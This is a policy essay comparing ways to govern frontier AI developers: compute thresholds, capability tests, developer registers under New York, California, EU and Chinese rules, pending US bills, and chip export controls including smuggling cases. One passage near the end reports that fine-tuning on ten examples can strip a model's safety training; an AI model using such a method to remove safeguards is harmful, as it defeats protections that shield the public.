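When President Biden's administration chose 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The number would nearly double every year, and the rule would mostly cover models less exceptional than the few it was written for.

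The threshold also misses models it was meant to cover. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, the disclosure is evidence against using 10²⁶ FLOP to separate the leading models from the rest.

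McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. Epoch's projection may therefore also be too high, to the extent that it relies on outside estimates for secretive companies. A 10²⁶ threshold could cover many inefficient followers and still miss some efficient leaders.

In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that planned laws relied on ever-larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, which it expects to cover more of its own models. That would bring in many of the models now missed, but it would worsen the problem of covering too many, because Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025.

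A fixed capability score would also cover more models each year. But every model it covered would have reached the level that worried the legislature, and a developer could not avoid it just by training more efficiently. Drift is a good argument for capability triggers if the law is meant to address a particular danger. If the aim is only to watch the few most advanced developers, a regularly updated FLOP figure might work nearly as well.

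### The problem of timing

The main objection to capability triggers is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer planning a 100-day training run can estimate the total FLOP beforehand and report it to a regulator. A capability test of the finished model comes on day 100, too late for the government to stop a dangerous training run. By then, staff can already use the model and a thief can copy it.

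How serious this is depends on the danger. A test before release is early enough to keep a model from helping members of the public make weapons, provided nobody steals it first, but too late if the worry is what a company does with its models internally. Anthropic's internal model is about 7 points ahead of its best public one, or roughly half a year at the recent pace. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before using such models for AI research. That would leave time for tests, but companies would still have to keep the models secure in the meantime.

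A rule could combine the two triggers. A compute estimate made before training would trigger only light duties: notifying an authority, securing the model's parameters and agreeing on a schedule of tests. The heavier duties would depend on the test results. The EU's approach is similar, except that training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP brings the full duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

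A compute filter makes a more serious mistake when it excludes a dangerous model than when it includes a harmless one, because nobody tests the dangerous model, while the harmless model's developer only loses some time on tests. Ansari gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model works much longer on each question. Developers can also distil a smaller model from a larger one by training it on the larger one's outputs.

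The filter should therefore be much lower than a threshold that triggers heavy duties. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $174 million, 10²⁵ about $17 million and 10²⁴ under $2 million. A filter at 10²⁴ would cover many companies and some university projects, so the first round of tests would have to be cheap and largely automatic. Cheaper chips would bring in more developers, and analog chips would need a different filter, perhaps based on spending.

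Developers could also train small models first, use them to try to forecast the large model's capability, and give the regulator that forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law relates the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular tests to its training budget, if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Suppose a small model gets 50% of the answers right, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the logarithm of accuracy. A model trained with ten times the compute would get 71%, and one trained with a hundred times the compute would get 84%.

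Such forecasts are useful for planning but a weak basis for an exemption. They assume that the developer keeps the same training recipe, and they predict scores on popular benchmarks, which may be a poor measure of a model's ability to help make weapons. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Testing during training is more promising. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. If a regulator applied the same ratio within a single 100-day run, it would test the model on day 25 and not again until day 100, so fixed dates would work better. Testers would also need to give each unfinished model some further training, because a base model often can't follow instructions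 well enough for a test to measure its capabilities. They would have to test again during reinforcement learning, when capability can rise quickly with no change in loss.

Capability triggers depend on tests that can keep up with the models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The regulator also has to know whom to test. A developer that stays below the compute filter, or doesn't file an estimate, could finish a dangerous model before any authority had heard of the company.

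## The case for registering models and developers

Registration rules apply to companies and their models, so nobody has to count chips. Whether a company trains on GPUs or photonic chips, officials can learn from its registration who built a model, who owns the company and whom to contact after hours.

Governments register many things without approving them. Medical device makers, for example, have to register their factories with the US Food and Drug Administration every year, and the agency's rules state that registration does not mean approval. Such registers are most useful in an emergency. If a model starts breaking into hospital networks, an official with a register can reach its developer within minutes. Without one, the official might spend the first day working out which company to call, especially if the developer is small or foreign.

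### The 2023 proposal and a later design

In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a US national registry for large AI models. They thought the government knew too little about which large models existed and what they could do. Developers would have given officials technical details in confidence, to protect their trade secrets from rivals.

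Hadfield developed the idea in 2024 with Elliot McKernon and others at the research group Convergence Analysis. Their registry would record a model's architecture, size, training data and training compute, among other things. They proposed enforcing it less through fines than by allowing third parties to use only registered models. A developer that didn't register would lose its customers, which would probably worry most companies more than a fine.

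This design includes training compute, which is a count of operations, but a register can include that figure without using it to decide which developers have to report. If a developer with analog chips leaves the field blank, or gives its electricity use instead, the register still contains its name and telephone number.

Cuéllar later helped lead the expert group whose report shaped California's frontier AI law. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) with Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others. It covers how the state should implement that law. California nevertheless chose not to set up a registry.

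### How the existing schemes work

New York has come closest to a register of models and developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor, runs the scheme.

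New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to list the names it does business under, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. This threshold is much stricter than the 25% in the US government's 2024 proposal for cloud customers. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. Developers jointly fund the office.

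New York's Act created a register of developers rather than models. It doesn't require developers to give any information about their models when they register, not even the names, although the office may add questions. To find out which models a company has built, a reader would have to look in the other documents the Act requires, such as the safety framework and transparency reports that large developers must publish.

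California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report on their websites when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. An official who wanted a list of developers would have to compile it from these documents. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits.

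The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of each model that meets its criterion for systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. In China, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, since 2022. Since 2023, generative AI services with the same potential have also had to pass a security assessment. The regulator publishes lists of both, and 302 generative services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

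| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | What the developer discloses | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, registration | A model above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027, then every two years | Names, offices, owners and contacts | List of developers | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| California | A model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | On releasing a model | Transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | Both documents, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
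| EU | A model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission designates | Two weeks after crossing the threshold or learning that it will | Evidence that the model meets the criterion | List of models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, algorithms | A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people | 10 working days after launch | Type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment | List of algorithms | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 |
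| China, generative AI | The same kind of service, offered to the public | Before launch, in practice | Security assessment, including training data and tests of the model's answers | List of services | Suspension of the service |

New York's daily penalty is small. A company that failed to register for a year would owe $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue at which the duty begins. Chip Dispatch reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, and the registration penalty is added to any others that apply. Still, a large company would more likely register to avoid being the only one missing from a public list than to avoid the penalties.

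### The FLOP figure behind the register

New York's duty to register depends on a FLOP threshold, although the registration section doesn't state it. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, and a company can be one only if it has trained a frontier model, which the Act defines as a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company therefore has to estimate its training compute before it knows whether to register, and the state may have to repeat the estimate before it can fine a company for failing to register.

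A developer has to register if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would have to register because of a single large model, even though most of the models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duty to register, whatever its revenue. A company that trained on analog chips could argue that it had performed no countable operations and so had never trained a frontier model. China's filing rules avoid this problem because they depend on a service's potential effect on public opinion.

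New York's legislators had first tried to combine a test based on computing operations with one based on cost. The original Act set a $100 million floor for compute costs and also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Lawmakers replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue requirement, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

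The cost floor would have covered fewer developers as chips got cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $174 million on rented H100s, which is well above the floor. If chips did ten times as much work per dollar, the same run would cost about $17 million, and the floor would exempt the developer. Revenue doesn't fall when chips get cheaper, so the amendment was probably an improvement on that point, though dropping distilled models opened another gap.

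### Triggers that don't count operations

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for what they called entity-based regulation, in which a company's duties depend on its characteristics. They said many of the risks come from how a company runs its research, protects its discoveries and uses its models internally, and that rules tied to individual models fit these risks poorly. They suggested spending on AI research and development as a trigger for the duties. Developers' shift from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning has caused serious problems for compute thresholds, but it wouldn't affect a spending trigger much, because the company has to pay for either kind of training.

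The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), already defines such spending. Its July text counts money paid for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats it for tax. It adds up the spending of a company and its affiliates, so a developer can't escape the bill by splitting into subsidiaries. An accountant could check most of this without understanding AI chips, though a company with many products could argue about which engineers' salaries count.

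Two imaginary companies show what different triggers would cover. One is a start-up with 30 employees, $20 million in revenue and photonic chips that do ten times as much work per dollar as an H100. For $17 million, it trains a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations on GPUs. The other is a trading firm that has $8 billion in revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, but uses its models only for its own trading and never releases them.

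| Trigger | The start-up | The trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| AI spending above $1 billion over three years | Not covered | Covered |
| More than a million users | Covered only if its product becomes popular | Not covered |
| Release to the public | Covered from its first release | Not covered |

Company size is a good guide to who can afford frontier training on today's hardware, but it becomes less reliable as chips improve. Revenue is also a weak test because it measures commercial success. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $1.5 billion a year on AI with no revenue. A $500 million revenue test would require the trading firm to register but exempt this laboratory, even though they do similar research.

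User numbers are a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty model could affect, and the EU considers them when deciding whether to designate a model. But user numbers don't measure what one malicious user could do, and a developer that lets people download its model can't count those who run copies on their own machines.

A release trigger would cover even the smallest company, but legislators would have to define release. Ball's separate draft statute distinguishes four ways to distribute a model: publishing the parameters, publishing them with the code and training data under an open-source licence, running the model for users over a network, and installing it on their devices. The July FRONTIER text is broader. Under it, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could stretch that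 exception by calling its early customers testers.

Requiring a company to meet every trigger makes these gaps worse, because it can escape the rule by missing just one. The start-up might count as having trained a frontier model if New York treated the equivalent GPU operations as real ones, but its revenue would still keep it off the register. An earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would not have counted it as a frontier developer, because the draft excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. State laws, by contrast, use revenue only to decide which frontier developers are large.

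A law could instead require registration from any company that either releases a general-purpose model or spends more than, say, $100 million a year on AI. The trading firm and the investor-funded laboratory would have to register at once, and the start-up would have to register on the day it released its model. No trigger based on the company would identify the start-up earlier, because its staff, spending and revenue look like those of thousands of other technology companies.

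### What separates registration from approval

A developer that only has to register can go ahead once it has filed, even if no official ever reads the filing, whereas one that needs approval must wait for a decision. Reporting and licensing differ in the same way for data centers. New York's law resembles licensing in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, but the registration section gives the office no power to reject a complete and truthful statement.

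Some schemes fall in between. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would make developers submit models for evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate them. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

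China's process for generative AI services is officially called filing, but in practice it is approval. Provincial officials test a service before it completes the process, and a company that launches a service to the public without completing it may have to suspend the service. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the trading firm would not have to file there.

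### How three federal bills choose whom to cover

Three main proposals are before the US Congress, and they differ most on approval. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. The July text starts from the same 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and then sorts developers by money, using totals for the company and its affiliates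 over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum, but it has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a new model. Large ones would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that they would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for not registering. The spending test doesn't depend on the type of chip, but it applies only after a company has crossed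 the compute threshold. The trading firm could spend $1.5 billion a year on many models of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each without coming under the Act.

The July text also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But if developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the Under Secretary would need a new Act of Congress to lower the threshold to match. The Under Secretary also could not adopt the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that Anthropic now recommends. If chips change as much as they might, this restriction is the worst feature of the bill, though the drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that the law would never be extended to them.

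Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the bill's subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A licensing law needs a much more exact definition than that, because a mistake in its trigger could delay a harmless developer's product for months. With a register, the same mistake would mean an afternoon of filling in forms.

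Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still consulting on the SAFE AI Act. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to frontier models without giving a threshold, and describes a law meant to adapt as the technology changes. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, so the trading firm would not be exempt merely because it released nothing. CAISI could also limit the growth of a developer's capabilities or its inputs to development. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

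A narrower House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would let officials designate the models it covers. Designation doesn't require a formula, so officials could designate a model trained on any hardware. But they can designate only models they know about, and they would be more likely to know about a model if its developer had to register.

### The White House review

President Trump's administration already reviews models before release, without an Act of Congress. An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. By late July the government was close to finishing a framework for these reviews, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026), but companies still did not know exactly how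 the process would work, what counted as a frontier model, or whether they could really refuse.

The arrangement now seems voluntary mainly in name. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

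The review can reach a company whatever chips it uses, since the White House can ask the companies it knows about. With so few leading developers, that may work well enough for now. The review is less likely to reach the photonic start-up, whose founders might not realise they were expected to submit a model. An unclear scope also gives officials a lot of discretion. A company that has annoyed the administration can't point to a statute to show it has done everything required, as a developer that has filed in New York could.

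### Trivial entries and missing ones

Critics worry that registers fill up with entries nobody needs, which would certainly happen if every released model had to be registered. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts more than two million, most of them variations on somebody else's work. An official who spent ten minutes on each entry would need about 185 working years to read them all. Ball's draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the result, so a register using this definition would need an exemption for small changes.

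Registering companies rather than models keeps the number of entries down, because a developer with 50 models files once. A long register can still be useful if officials don't have to read it. Britain's register of companies has more than five million entries, and hardly anyone looks at most of them until a company goes bankrupt or a journalist investigates it. A long AI register would be a problem mainly if each entry required a review, as in China, or if it distracted a small office from the few developers that mattered.

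New York's office is very small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, the state's attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A few people can easily keep a list of perhaps a dozen large companies, but they would have a harder time finding a company that should be on the list and isn't.

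That is the more serious objection, since the developers a government most needs to know about may be the least likely to register. Registration still helps a little, because failing to file is an easy offence to prove. A prosecutor has to show only that the company met the trigger and didn't file, not that its model is dangerous. If the trigger is spending or release, the evidence might be a set of accounts or a web page. If it is 10²⁶ operations on unfamiliar chips, engineers could disagree at trial about whether the company reached it.

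Making other companies check the register would help more. Under the 2024 design by Hadfield and colleagues, a hospital or bank could not use an unregistered model, so a developer that wanted customers would have to register. Cloud providers could also ask for a registration number before renting out a large cluster. Neither check would affect a company that trained a model on its own machines and kept it to itself. They would also do little about a model whose parameters a foreign developer had posted online, because anyone could download them without going through a supplier.

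### From a register to a licence

Opponents also fear that a register is the first step towards licensing, and there is some evidence for this in New York. On November 6, four days before the portal opened, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed successor to a law that had not yet taken effect. The proposal would give regulators more authority over model development, require audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing resources companies use. Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

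Legislators could turn New York's register into a licensing scheme with little redrafting. The law already forbids large developers to operate without a current filing, so the only change needed would be to let the office refuse a filing. Supporters of licensing may see that as a good reason to start with a register. Opponents could ask for a clause requiring the office to accept every complete filing, though a later legislature could repeal it.

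But the federal government moved towards approval without a register. The White House began reviewing models before any federal law required developers to identify themselves, and Schiff could propose licences without a list of who would need them. Pressure for licensing seems to come mostly from alarm about what the models can do. An alarmed government without a register may well choose a cruder rule because it doesn't know how many companies it is dealing with.

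Registration can also suit people who distrust detailed regulation. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Asking a company for its name, owners and a contact is hardly prescriptive, and those questions won't go out of date when the chips change. But the register depends on companies to answer them. If the trading firm bought its own hardware, released nothing and ignored the duty, the register would not show that it had an AI program, though whoever sold it the chips would have a record of the sale.

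## The case that other levers fail without control of chips

The trading firm that ignored the register still had to buy its accelerators from somebody, and the case for regulating chips first rests on that purchase. A government can order the firm to register, test its models and admit inspectors, but if the firm refuses, the government needs a way to notice and something to withhold. Control of chips provides both, because nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of accelerators and very few companies can make them.

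Without control of chips, the argument goes, rules on data centers, cloud services and models bind only those who choose to stay within their reach. A cloud provider can turn a customer away, but the customer can then buy its own machines. A data center operator that objects to a site licence can set up in another country. A capability test requires a developer willing to hand over the model. US policy gives this argument some support, because the Commerce Department threatens to withhold further chips to enforce its 2026 rule on remote access.

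Controlling chips also gives a government a chance to act early. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment but argue that such rules can't prevent the worst harms on their own. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips, while one copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen. Inspectors therefore have a few large sites to watch during training, but afterwards a thief could run a stolen copy almost anywhere. Even a small deployment could do great damage if somebody used it to design a pathogen and shared the design. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by regulating the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

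### Where the four properties come from

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They were writing about AI that runs on GPUs, but most of these properties have causes other than the use of GPUs.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they draw so much power. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough for a small agency to check. A TPU cluster with the same power draw would be just as easy to detect. They acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers spread training runs across sites, and that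 an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody has yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer.

Compute is excludable because it is physical. Two people can't use the same chip at full speed at the same time, and whoever has the chip can unplug it. By contrast, the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s because people could copy it. A photonic chip would be as excludable as a GPU, but the power to exclude belongs to whoever holds the chip. A government that wants to keep chips from a particular buyer needs the sellers to obey, which is realistic only if there are few of them. For a regulator, excludability therefore depends largely on the concentrated supply chain.

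Compute is quantifiable because GPUs and TPUs do digital arithmetic. Officials can count these chips and look up their speeds, although the export rules have run into complications over number formats and memory. Officials could count analog chips too, but they couldn't tell from the count how large a model the chips could train.

The supply chain's concentration comes mostly from advanced chipmaking. In 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Of these figures, only Nvidia's share of data center GPU design, over 90%, is specific to GPUs. If TPUs replaced GPUs, Nvidia would lose that position, but TSMC also makes Google's chips,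 so governments could still regulate chips through the factories and lithography machines.

Analog and photonic chips could change this. Their makers can often use older processes, which many more factories run, including factories in China. If such chips became good enough to train frontier models, an export ban on the newest lithography machines would do little to stop anyone from getting the chips. The chips-first view could therefore still hold if other chips replaced GPUs, but only if those chips also needed leading-edge factories.

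### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

"Control of chips" ranges from customs records to remote off-switches. In the April 2026 review of hardware-level governance, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor compute, verify claims about it or enforce rules, and rated how close each was to use. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari gave some mechanisms two ratings because they come in easier and harder versions.

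| Rating | Main examples | New features in the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, workload classification with cooperative customers, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, site inspections, cutting off cloud customers, export controls, reporting above compute thresholds, restrictions on chipmaking equipment | No |
| Near-term (engineering but no basic research) | Customer screening, a chip registry, location checks based on signal delay, limits on cluster size | Mostly no |
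| Requires research and development | Compute meters on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches, licences that the hardware enforces | Mostly yes |
| Speculative | Joint control of training runs by several governments, networking limits inside the chip | Yes |

The nine mechanisms in the top row all work from outside the chip, and domestic regulators can already do a good deal with them. A treaty between governments that distrust each other would need more. Ansari finds that on-chip meters, proof of training and off-switches would be among the most useful mechanisms for such a treaty, but none is ready. This mismatch is only partial, because Ansari's core list for treaties also includes site inspections and supply chain controls, which governments can use now. The ratings reflect one person's reading of the public literature, and chip companies or intelligence agencies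 may be further along.

No government has an on-chip meter yet, so a change in hardware would delay the introduction of one. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects governments' leverage over chipmakers to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If developers switched to a new type of accelerator in January 2030 and the work had to start again, it would finish between mid-2035 and the start of 2038. Only the fastest version of that project would finish before even the optimistic date.

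Some of the work would carry over to new chips. A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return, whatever the chip computes. A registry needs little more than a serial number that is hard to fake. But a meter that counts FLOP would be useless on an analog chip until engineers agreed on what to count. Anyone who expects the hardware to change has a good reason to fund location checks and registries before meters.

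O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that research on these tools has to start before governments need them, because changes to chips take so long to reach the market. They also want the mechanisms to work with a variety of chips and cluster layouts. Ansari's review doesn't systematically cover brain-inspired, optical or quantum hardware, so its ratings give little guidance on how hard it would be to make mechanisms work with the most unfamiliar designs.

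### How many chips leak

Critics of the chips-first view reply that chips also get past controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. A developer who put them all in one cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

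Other cases may be larger. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 GPUs if each held eight. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the Trump administration says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The charges are unproven, and the chips probably went to many buyers.

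Buyers can also get around controls without smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. Strict controls may also encourage the target country to develop its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones let evasion continue.

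Defenders can fairly answer that 5,300 chips are less than 0.04% of the world's AI compute, and that a smuggled chip costs more and comes without the manufacturer's support. The global share matters if the aim is to slow a rival's whole industry, but much less if the aim is to prevent any unregistered developer from training one dangerous model, because a few thousand chips may be enough for that.

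### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs AI infrastructure, bought Nvidia chips. In December 2025, Bloomberg raised the possibility that the company had helped move restricted chips into China. Megaspeed denies this, and no authority has publicly established that it happened.

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gave their account in a joint statement in mid-November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As 黃 points out, the departments announced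 no charges in the statement and did not give the number of chips.

On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. This judgement about risk is not a finding that any chip reached China. The companies now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

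Megaspeed says inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia found no violations, but the US government has not publicly cleared the company. Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

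The Megaspeed case is a problem for the chips-first view even if the company did nothing wrong. Two years after investigators became suspicious, Megaspeed still needed outside lawyers to count its chips, even though they came from a single dominant seller. Relying on one seller for control also puts that seller in an unusual position. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing approval from senior officials. Commerce officials deny that those senior officials interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

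Still, the authorities were able to request sales records. Nvidia stopped selling to the company within about a month of that request, and Commerce could later blacklist it without proving a crime. Officials trying to recover a copied model would have had no comparable supply to cut off.

### Giving up on input controls

Some critics would stop trying to control inputs and focus instead on how people use AI and how well society withstands misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a full case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because training gets cheaper and the know-how spreads. They add that trying would leave society dependent on a few companies, so one failure or theft could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks land, such as the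 email filters and browser protections that block phishing regardless of who wrote the message or which model they used.

Ansari reports that the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That claim is too strong for frontier training, which still needs thousands of accelerators, but it is closer to the truth for small models that run on a laptop.

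Evidence on costs supports the critics. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Gomes also cites experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Controls on large clusters would not detect a job that small. Gomes still concludes that governments should build safeguards into chips, because restricting open models would push users towards unsupervised hardware. To catch such a small job, those safeguards would have to cover consumer devices, but Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy.

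Rules on use have practical advantages too. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that commercial technology already supported 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own model, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who gives up on controlling inputs such as chips therefore has to rely heavily on society's defences, which take time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to spread over decades, but their argument is weaker if hospitals and water companies have only a year or two to secure their systems.

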